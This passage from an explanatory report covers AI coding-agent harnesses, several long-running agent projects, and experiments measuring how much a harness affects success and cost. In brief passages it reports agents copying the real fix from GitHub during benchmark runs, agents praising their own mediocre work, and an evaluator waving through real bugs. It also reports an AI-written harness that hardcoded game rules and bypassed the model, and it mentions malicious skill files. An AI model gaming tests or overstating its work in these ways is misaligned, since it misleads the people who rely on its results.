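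Sub-agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't. Two that edit the same file may overwrite each other's changes, so Claude Code can give them separate working copies of the project. Its background sub-agents can't ask the user for permission, so the harness denies any action that would need it. Hermes runs three sub-agents at a time by default and doesn't let them start others. Mistral Vibe allows only one kind of sub-agent, which can explore the code but not change it, and Mini-SWE-agent and Aider don't have sub-agents.

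Barbaste and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that a multi-agent research system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. The estimate doesn't show how much the sub-agents add, because it doesn't compare the system with a single agent doing the same research.

### Extensions

Users can add their own rules and abilities to most harnesses. For example, a hook that rejects edits to `invoices.py` would enforce the user's instruction even if a summary omitted it. However, the hook has to cover every way the model could change the file. If it checks only the editing tool, the model could still use a shell command.

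A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, such as preparing a release. Most harnesses at first show the model only the skill's name and description, and the model chooses whether to read the rest, so a skill with a vague description may go unused. A skill from a stranger may contain malicious instructions, so Hermes scans new skills before installing them. Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills. Eight support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to tools that run as separate programs, such as a company's bug tracker.

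Harness developers have begun to copy each other's formats. Codex uses the same names as Claude Code for most of the events that trigger hooks, and OpenCode can load skills from Claude Code's folders. Mini-SWE-agent has neither hooks nor skills, and developers extend it by writing a replacement for one of its Python components.

### What the extra code is for

The 100 lines usually cited for mini-SWE-agent cover only the agent itself. The whole code base is closer to 5,000 lines, and it relies on a library called LiteLLM to communicate with models. Codex is still more than 200 times as large as that whole code base.

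Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the additional code in large harnesses serves purposes other than completing the task. About three-fifths of OpenCode's source code, excluding tests, consists of its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and a library for other programs. Codex includes a plugin marketplace and a voice feature. The extra code can let the user with the date calculations watch the work, undo a bad edit, resume after an interruption and pay less for repeated input. A benchmark that scores only the final patch doesn't measure these benefits.

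Some of the harness's code affects whether the task succeeds. If each step adds 3,000 tokens, mini-SWE-agent would fill a 200,000-token context window by step 67 at the latest and crash, however good the model is. The study can't show how often this matters because it didn't involve running the systems.

The researchers searched each project's dependencies and source code for LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and about a dozen other general-purpose frameworks, and found that none of the eleven runs its agent on one. Two cases are borderline. Aider can install LlamaIndex to answer questions about its own manual, and OpenCode uses a library from the company Vercel to communicate with models and pass on tool calls. The researchers don't count Vercel's library as an agent framework, although a stricter reader might.

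The finding doesn't hold for every coding agent. In Rombaut's sample, Prometheus runs on LangGraph, and Moatless Tools uses LlamaIndex to search code. Both have far fewer users than the best-known harnesses, judging by their ratings on the code-sharing site GitHub. Barbaste and colleagues think that developers of widely used harnesses avoid frameworks because a mistake could damage someone's code, so they need to see exactly what the model receives. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't interview any of the developers.

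### Who decided what

In the date example, the model and the programmers would have divided the decisions like this:

| Decision | Mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Which files to read and what to change | Model | Model |
| Which tools are available | Programmer | Programmer and user; the model can search for more |
| Whether a command may run | No check by default | Rules, a second model or the user |
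| When to shorten the history | Never happens | Programmer, by setting a threshold |
| What the summary keeps | No summary | Model |
| Whether to start a sub-agent | Not possible | Model, within limits set in code |
| When to stop | Model, unless the run reaches a limit | Model, unless the user or a limit intervenes |

All three systems are agents by Anthropic's definition, but Claude Code and Codex also contain small workflows. For example, during compaction in Claude Code, the code always removes images, requests a summary and restores some files, in that order. The model writes the summary but can't change the order of the steps.

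In Prometheus, code fixes the possible transitions between stages, such as reproducing a bug and editing the program, and the model chooses its own tools within each stage. Rombaut classifies it as a hybrid. Among the other twelve systems, the model controls the loop in nine, code controls the sequence of steps in Agentless and AutoCodeRover, and the user directs the process in Aider.

Aider's model has no tools, although people usually call Aider a coding agent. The user picks the files, the model writes the edits as text, and Aider's code applies them, runs the checks and returns any errors. By Anthropic's definition, Aider is closer to a workflow, even though it has several times as much code as mini-SWE-agent, which leaves almost every choice to the model.

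## How a harness keeps work going for hours or days

Leaving almost every choice to the model, as mini-SWE-agent does, works well for fixing a single bug. A task that takes days is harder because the context window fills up and errors accumulate. Compaction frees space in the window but can lose details, and it doesn't fix mistakes already in the code.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the probability that the whole task succeeds is

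0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now add a check that catches 90% of failures and never rejects good work, and let the agent retry each caught step once. A step can then succeed either at once or on the retry:

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9989

0.9989¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The check makes ruined steps about nine times rarer, so a task can be about nine times as long with the same chance of success. But a task of 1,000 steps would still succeed only about a third of the time.

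As with the voting workflow, real errors aren't independent, because they often share a cause such as a misread instruction. If that made retries work only half the time, the 90% would fall to 58%. A check based on the same misunderstanding wouldn't catch the error at all.

Dependence between failures can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. If nine of ten projects have a sound plan and no failures, while a bad plan makes each step of the tenth fail 10% of the time, the average failure rate per step is still 1%, but nine projects succeed without any check. Many mistakes also aren't fatal, because an agent can often go back and repair them.

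In long coding projects, one error tends to lead to others. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which, toward the end, new features often broke old ones. At OpenAI, Lopopolo found that Codex copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, so a poor early choice could spread through the whole program.

### Memory in files

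Anthropic described its first design for this problem in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025. Even with compaction, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't produce a good copy of the company's chatbot site, claude.ai, from a one-line request. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes see how much already existed and declare the job done.

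Anthropic's remedy was a chain of sessions, each of which begins with an empty transcript and learns about the earlier work from files. The opening session has its own prompt. It writes a script that starts the program, a log called `claude-progress.txt` and a list of features to build, and it saves the first version of the project in Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 entries. An entry for the online shop from the earlier examples might look like this:

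```
{ "description": "Vouchers expire 30 days after purchase",
  "steps": ["Buy a voucher dated January 31, 2024",
            "Check that it expires on March 1, 2024"],
  "passes": false }
```

Every feature starts out marked as failing, so a later session can't easily mistake a half-built product for a finished one. Anthropic staff said at AI Engineer Europe 2026, a developer conference, that they chose the JSON format shown here because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

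Each later session reads the log and the Git history, builds one feature, tests it, saves the code and updates the log. The Git history contains the exact changes and lets a session undo them, while the log records their purpose and what work remains. The agents could also try out the website in a real browser, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025).

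The log can omit something important, just as a compaction summary can. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a later service that, like Hermes, keeps the full history outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new copy can read this history and resume from the last event. Anthropic has since described a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organize its memory and correct mistakes.

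Anthropic also found that it could remove context resets from its early design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as its context window filled, which the company called "context anxiety". Compaction wasn't enough to fix this, so the harness had to reset the context by clearing the window completely and starting a new agent from written notes. By March 2026, Anthropic reported in *Harness design for long-running application development* that the problem had largely gone away with Opus 4.5. The company dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with compaction. But this design also had a separate planner and evaluator, so it doesn't show that compaction alone would have been enough for Opus 4.5.

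### Repeating until a check passes

A simpler way to keep an agent working is to restart it with the same prompt until a test succeeds:

```
while not all_tests_pass():
    run_new_session("Read PLAN.md and PROGRESS.md. Do the next task, "
                    "run the tests, save your work and update PROGRESS.md.")
```

Developers call this a Ralph loop, after the *Simpsons* character Ralph Wiggum. It puts a second loop around the agent loop, so when the model ends a session, the script starts another unless the tests pass. In practice the script also needs a limit on the number of sessions, like `max_steps` in the simple agent loop. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani thinks a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. Osmani also thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes this pattern recoverable, secure and easier to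 observe.

People use the name "Ralph loop" loosely. Carlini compares the compiler project's script to one, although the script had no test for completion and would have run forever. Lopopolo uses the name for a cycle in which Codex revises a change until every reviewing agent approves it.

The loop only keeps the work going, so the result depends on the check. If the voucher test used only dates in 2023, the run would stop with the leap-year bug unfixed. Carlini wanted a nearly perfect check for this reason, and put most of the effort into the tests and feedback around the agents.

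Some qualities have no exact test, such as whether a design looks good. Another agent can judge them, but Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. The March 2026 harness therefore gave the judging to a separate agent:

- A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It avoids technical detail, because an error there would carry over into everything built from it.
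- A generator writes the program, originally in "sprints" of one feature each.
- An evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would, reports bugs and fails any sprint that falls below a set standard.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator jointly set written criteria for what would count as finished. One sprint had 27 criteria. Even so, the evaluator would at first find real problems, dismiss them as minor and approve the work. Anthropic's developer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before its judgments seemed reasonable.

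In one comparison, Opus 4.5 was asked to build a program for making retro video games. Working alone, it produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game, although the developer playing it got stuck behind a wall too high to jump over. According to the blog yx-yan, the solo run took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness run took 6 hours and cost $200. The harness run also attempted far more, since the planner had expanded the request to 16 features. The comparison shows that the extra work can be worthwhile, but not which part of the harness improved the result.

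Anthropic then removed parts of the harness one at a time. With Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed sprints, and Anthropic moved the evaluator to the end of the run. This version built a music production program in about four hours for $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still found gaps the generator had missed, including a record button that didn't capture any sound. The evaluator couldn't judge the music because Claude can't hear.

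Other researchers have added an outer loop to existing harnesses. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a loop that repeats rounds of planning, coding and testing, and keeps the final evaluation separate from the tests used during coding. After three rounds, the harnesses scored on average 52% higher, in relative terms, on software benchmarks than they did alone. Some of this gain may come simply from the extra rounds of work. In a run lasting several days and more than 70 rounds, the system built a playable first-person shooter.

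### Many agents at once

A chain of sessions does one thing at a time. Running several agents together is faster if they can divide up the work, but Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found this difficult. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes several failed attempts.

At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Each had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents took the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Lin's team then replaced the locks with a check that rejected a change only if the file had been updated since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

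The version that worked had separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each completed a task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and any new cycle started fresh. The team also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between workers, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

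Carlini successfully coordinated 16 agents using locks and no planner. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared project, and if another agent tried to claim the same task, Git forced it to choose a different one. The compiler's tests supplied hundreds of separate problems, which may be why so little coordination was enough.

This arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel with the established compiler GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in that selection. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

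In mathematics, agents can divide work according to the structure of a proof. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform developed at Columbia University that splits a large theorem into small "missions" and records which results depend on which. Once the statement of an intermediate theorem is fixed, one agent can prove it while another uses it in a later proof. Before this platform, agents attempting a very large proof lost track of these dependencies and repeated each other's work.

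### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that the announcement got more than six million views and wrote that the browser only half worked.

Lin reports that the agents wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code worked or was necessary. Lin published the code and a screenshot, but not the cost or any results from standard browser tests. The number of agents is also unclear. Lin mentions hundreds of workers running at once, while the headline of Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) refers to "thousands of parallel agents".

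The phrase "without human intervention" describes only the week of the run. People had already designed the roles and experimented extensively with the prompts, which Lin considered more important than the harness or the model. The system also needed regular fresh starts because agents drifted from the goal.

### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Carlini reported that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler in two weeks, for just under $20,000. It had 100,000 lines of code, could build Linux for three families of processors and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

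The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all 16 had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted at most

16 × 14 × 24 / 2,000 ≈ 2.7 hours

So the "two weeks" consisted of many short sessions, each of which had to learn about the project from its files.

The "Almost" in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, because the agents had some human help. Carlini watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to expose them, though without supervising each session. Carlini also added stricter automatic checks when the agents kept breaking old features, and devised the comparison with GCC when they got stuck on Linux. Without this help, the loop would have kept running, but the agents might not have made much more progress.

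The compiler also had substantial limits. It relied on GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was too large. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with every optimization on, the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new fixes often broke something else.

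### OpenAI's million-line product

The OpenAI project that helped spread the phrase "harness engineering" lasted five months, but people and agents did the work together. Three engineers, later seven, used Codex to make and merge roughly 1,500 changes. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* identifies the product as a data analyst agent. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used it by February 2026.

The engineers still chose the tasks, turned users' complaints into requirements and, whenever Codex failed, worked out which tool or rule it lacked. Lopopolo first tried putting all the instructions in one large AGENTS.md file. It took up space that the task needed and soon went out of date, so the team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. Automatic checks enforced rules about the code's structure.

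For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down their standards and had agents regularly check for violations. Accounts differ slightly on how much of the work people reviewed. Lopopolo wrote in February that people could review changes but didn't have to, while ZenML lists "zero human code reviews" as a rule of the project.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, and the post gives no cost or error rate. Böckeler accepted that it was a real product, but was commenting on OpenAI's own account of it. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a code base will stay coherent over several years.

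### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The best-verified of these long projects, from the autumn of 2026, concerned Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof dates from 1995, but nobody had fully rewritten it in a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did so in 11 days, working "largely autonomously" in the programming language Lean. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

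People built the harness, based on Prove2Me, and wrote the theorem's one-line statement. They occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but wrote none of the proof. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, writing intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them.

If each intermediate theorem had a 99% chance of success and no second attempt, the chance of proving all 29,500 would be about 1 in 10¹²⁹. Adding the check and single retry from the earlier calculation would raise it only to about 1 in 10¹⁴. Lean changes these odds because it rejects every invalid proof, and the agents can try again as often as necessary. A badly chosen intermediate statement can waste effort, but it can't make the final proof wrong. Few other tasks have a check this good, so the result is weaker evidence of how agents would do on a product whose faults only users notice.

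Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a separate effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and ran an independent checker. "It checks out," he wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The new proof covers only prime exponents from 17 upward, but earlier formal proofs cover the smaller ones. Buzzard thought the new proof added essentially nothing to mathematics, because it follows the published one. He was more impressed that a swarm of agents could formalize thousands of pages in 11 days. He had received £1 million for a five-year project and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

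In November, Anthropic repeated the feat with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a harness with general tools and a shared database. The specialized platform may therefore have become less necessary, as Anthropic's context resets did, but the model and the number of agents also changed.

### What "worked for days" means

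| | Cursor's browser | C compiler | OpenAI's product | Fermat proof (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Close to a week | Two weeks | Five months | 11 days |
| Agents and sessions | Hundreds of agents at once; no session count | 16 agents; nearly 2,000 sessions | No count; about 1,500 merged changes | Dozens of agents |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens; no price | Just under $20,000 | No figure | Unknown to Buzzard |
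| What people wrote or repaired | Agent roles and prompts | Tests, automatic checks and the comparison with GCC | Tasks, requirements and rules; Friday clean-ups | The harness and the one-line goal; occasional comments |
| Check on the result | A judge agent; a published screenshot | Test suites and real programs such as Linux | Tests, agent reviews and daily use | Lean |
| Outside view | Goldman: it only half worked | InfoQ: "almost" without intervention | Böckeler: a real product, based on OpenAI's account | Buzzard: the proof passes |
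| Main gap in the public account | Price and browser test results | Hours Carlini spent on the tests | Cost and error rate | Cost |
| What "worked" for that long | A programmed team that regularly started afresh | 16 parallel chains of fresh sessions | People directing many separate runs | A programmed team sharing a map of the proof |

None of these projects consisted of one agent working continuously from start to finish. Of the accounts of the three software projects, only Lopopolo's gives the length of an individual run, "upwards of six hours" on a single task, often while the engineers slept. Such a run is much closer to what most people imagine when they hear that an AI worked on its own, but it was a small part of a five-month project.

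The longer durations depend heavily on the harness and the budget. Carlini's script would have kept starting sessions for two weeks even if the model had never produced a working compiler.

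## How much of the performance comes from the harness

A short script can keep a model working for two weeks, but the work may still be poor. To measure a harness's effect, researchers give the same model the same tasks and change only the harness. Some found almost no difference in success rates, while others report gaps of 28 percentage points or a hundredfold difference in cost.

### Commercial harnesses and simple loops

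In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, checked whether its own harnesses were limiting models' performance. It measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR usually runs models in one of two harnesses, which it calls scaffolds. One is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, uses separate model calls before each action to suggest a strategy, propose actions and rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated one. Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into Claude Code and Codex than METR has into its harnesses, so skeptics expected models to do better in those products.

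In METR's comparison of harnesses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample imitates a new test by drawing tasks at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. Suppose a test has five tasks. Harness A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, and harness B solves tasks 1, 2 and 4, so they tie. One bootstrap sample might contain tasks 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, which A wins by 3 to 2. Another might contain tasks 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, which B wins by 4 to 2. Over thousands of samples, the share that each harness wins shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

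For Opus 4.5, each harness won about half the samples. The GPT-5 result leans toward METR's own harness, but the difference is not statistically significant. Neither percentage measures the size of the gap, because a harness that was only slightly better on nearly every task would win almost every sample.

METR gives several reasons for caution. Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens than the simpler harnesses, although quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary result. GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, might use Codex better than GPT-5 does. METR's adaptations of both products were still rough. The people who use these products mostly check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last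 step of its plan, assessed its solution as not very good and submitted it anyway.

The simple harnesses were also stronger baselines than they sound. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two harnesses for its model.

### Changing the harness or just running it again

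A model's output is partly random, so the same agent can solve different tasks each time it is tested. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used this variation as a baseline for comparing harnesses. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted 447 others. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs with access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

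In the median comparison, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as running the same system again. Changing the model altered 26%.

On the larger set, the models solved these shares of the tasks (averaged where there were two runs):

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
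| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 percentage points, even though mini-SWE-agent has a single tool and never shortens its history. Barbaste and colleagues had already noticed that mini-SWE-agent's published scores were in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger, but those scores came from different models and dates.

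The big exception in the table is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed by 8 to 9 points. A small difference in the code may explain much of the gap. When a reply hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit increased its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the improvement could be due to chance.

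Small tests can't settle such questions. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points about 80% of the time. Even a large test can mislead if nobody repeats it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

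Results also vary between runs, which weakens one argument for blaming the harness when a model fails. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five harnesses that all used GPT-4o on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best harness solved 147 tasks, and 184 were solved by at least one of the five. The paper treats the extra 37 as tasks that a better harness could solve. But rerunning the best harness would also have solved some new tasks. If a rerun changed 13% of the outcomes and half of those changes were new successes, one extra run would add about 20 tasks.

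### What happens to the cost

Harnesses have a clearer effect on the bill. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and chance could explain all but perhaps the largest gap. (A second count in the paper makes that gap 10 points.)

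For each harness, Vats and Golev divided the tokens used in all attempts, including failures, by the number of tasks solved. With Qwen, a harness called Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1,147,740, about 40 times as many. The ratio was similar with MiniMax.

That ratio is probably too high. Goose's figure works out at about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or little more than 700 for each of its 18 turns. An agent normally resends its instructions and history with every call, so 700 tokens is implausibly few. Goose reports only one total, which may leave out repeated input that the other harnesses count. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting but consider the ratio robust. The third harness, OpenHands, reports tokens the same way as OpenCode, and the gap between those two was a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

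A gap of about that size fits better with other results. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, found that the choice among popular harnesses had little effect on success but could double the cost of a solved task, from $0.35 to $0.70. In Liu and Han's runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash the most expensive cost three to four times as much. A solved task with GLM cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement for the extra money.

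Part of the difference comes from the text that a harness sends with every call. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But a harness that sends less text per call can still use more tokens overall if the model needs more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Each step lengthened the history, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

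Harnesses with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. Vats and Golev classified 6 of OpenHands' 50 attempts with one model, and 8 with the other, as submitting plausible but wrong solutions. They classified no attempts by Goose or OpenCode this way. The sample is too small for the exact counts to mean much, but a user of OpenHands would have had more reason to check its work.

### Weak baselines and specialized harnesses

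*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest cost differences. It analyzes results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which usually runs each model both in a general-purpose harness and in one designed for the particular benchmark. In the general-purpose harness, the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialized harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper estimates that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal two years of such progress.

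The order of the models changed too. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.17, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. This means that about 58% of pairs of models kept their order, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated rankings. On another benchmark, SciCode, the rankings were largely the same.

Gundlach and colleagues also used a regression to ask whether models or harnesses explained more of the results. They began with

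logit(accuracy) = benchmark effect + β × log(price) + error

The logit of an accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 94% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. This first regression had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so the benchmark and the price accounted for about 52% of the variation. The researchers then separately tried adding a term for each model and a term for each harness. R² rose more with the harness terms.

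This result is easy to overstate, because all 18 models were frontier models when they came out. Including a much weaker one would have made the choice of model look more important. The harnesses varied a great deal, and most appeared on only one benchmark, so some may be too specialized to be useful elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of their results depend on the general-purpose harness they used as a baseline, and that many of the other harnesses would have looked "comparatively amazing" against a baseline without tools. The regression also holds price constant, so a harness that is only cheaper counts as better. The result therefore doesn't contradict Liu and Han, who found small effects on success and larger ones on cost.

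Another comparison, however, suggests that the model affects success more than the harness does. Liu and Han cite *Agents' Last Exam*, a 2026 benchmark on which scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Twelve results tend to spread more than five, and most of them came from single runs, but the gap is large.

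In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that the harness had a much larger effect on success. The experiment tested five models on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each, and compared a ReAct loop with two harnesses that plan first. In one, a planner divides up the question, an actor works on the parts and a rater reviews progress. In the other, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures leave out attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those attempts count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst harnesses is 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was never more than 6 points.

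Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most. This is good evidence against assuming that the harness always matters less as models improve, but weaker evidence that planning helped. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, while the ReAct loop had a different web tool and no text editor. In Starace's regression, both planning harnesses had nearly the same advantage over ReAct for Opus, so the tools might account for much of it. The models' reasoning mode was also off, so the planning step may have replaced thinking that they would normally do themselves.

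Structure mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On the easier questions, it scored 22.6% when it had to write a full plan first. With the same tools, it scored much higher using the planner, actor and rater.

### Harnesses that agents design

If the best harness depends on the model, developers have to adjust it for each new model. Lin, Liu and colleagues automated this work in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026). They started with a harness whose only tool was a command line and ran GPT-5.4 in it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. One agent, also using GPT-5.4, diagnosed the failures, and another edited the harness. Each edit came with a prediction of which tasks it would fix and which it might break. The system checked these predictions in the next round and undid edits that hadn't worked.

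After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% with the same model. To find out which edits had helped, the researchers added each evolved component to the original harness by itself:

| Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original, with a command line only | 69.7% |
| With the new memory (12 lessons from earlier runs) | 75.3% |
| With the new tools | 73.0% |
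| With the new middleware, which forces a final check | 71.9% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% |
| With all four | 77.0% |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the model to verify its work, so together they make it repeat checks. They conclude that the improvement came from the memory, tools and middleware rather than the prompt. That is plausible, but each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so the middleware's gain and the prompt's loss each amount to about two tasks.

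The agent that edited the harness also predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11% of the tasks that they broke.

A more serious problem is that Lin and colleagues improved the harness on the same 89 tasks they used to score it. When they tested the finished harness on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, it raised the success rate from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, and used 12% fewer tokens. It also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points, but on the original 89 tasks.

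Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether spending the same computing budget on repeated attempts at each task would improve results more than evolving the harness. They used the method of Lin and colleagues, with one of its agents turned off, on three models and a corrected version of the benchmark. When the methods had no access to the tests, the original harness averaged 68.2% and the evolved one 67.4%, while five separate attempts, from which the model chose the best, reached 72.3%. When the methods could use the tests, five attempts in the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for five rounds of harness evolution.

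Wang and colleagues found that harness improvements generalized poorly to new tasks. This weakens the argument for improving the harness because it can help with every later task, while repeated attempts cost extra each time. They got better results in long games by adapting the harness to each game separately. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, this beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% in relative terms.

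Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure where such gains come from. They split the increase in score into three parts:

total gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

The researchers measured overfitting by removing shortcuts that work only on the benchmark and noting how far the score fell. They measured the effect of extra computation by giving the original harness as much computation as the new one. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Better design could have contributed at most the remainder, since the researchers may have missed some shortcuts.

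The most extreme case was ALFWorld, the text game from the ReAct experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the harness of a much weaker Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the success rate rose to 100%. The new harness was a 503-line program that contained rules for playing the game and never called the Qwen model, so the entire score came from the code Opus had written.

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain usually remained after this analysis. But in two of the cases where the analysis attributed none of the gain to overfitting or extra computation, the new harness did worse than the original on tasks it hadn't seen. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which each round mixes tasks from five benchmarks and only separate tasks count toward the final score.

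### Why the experiments disagree

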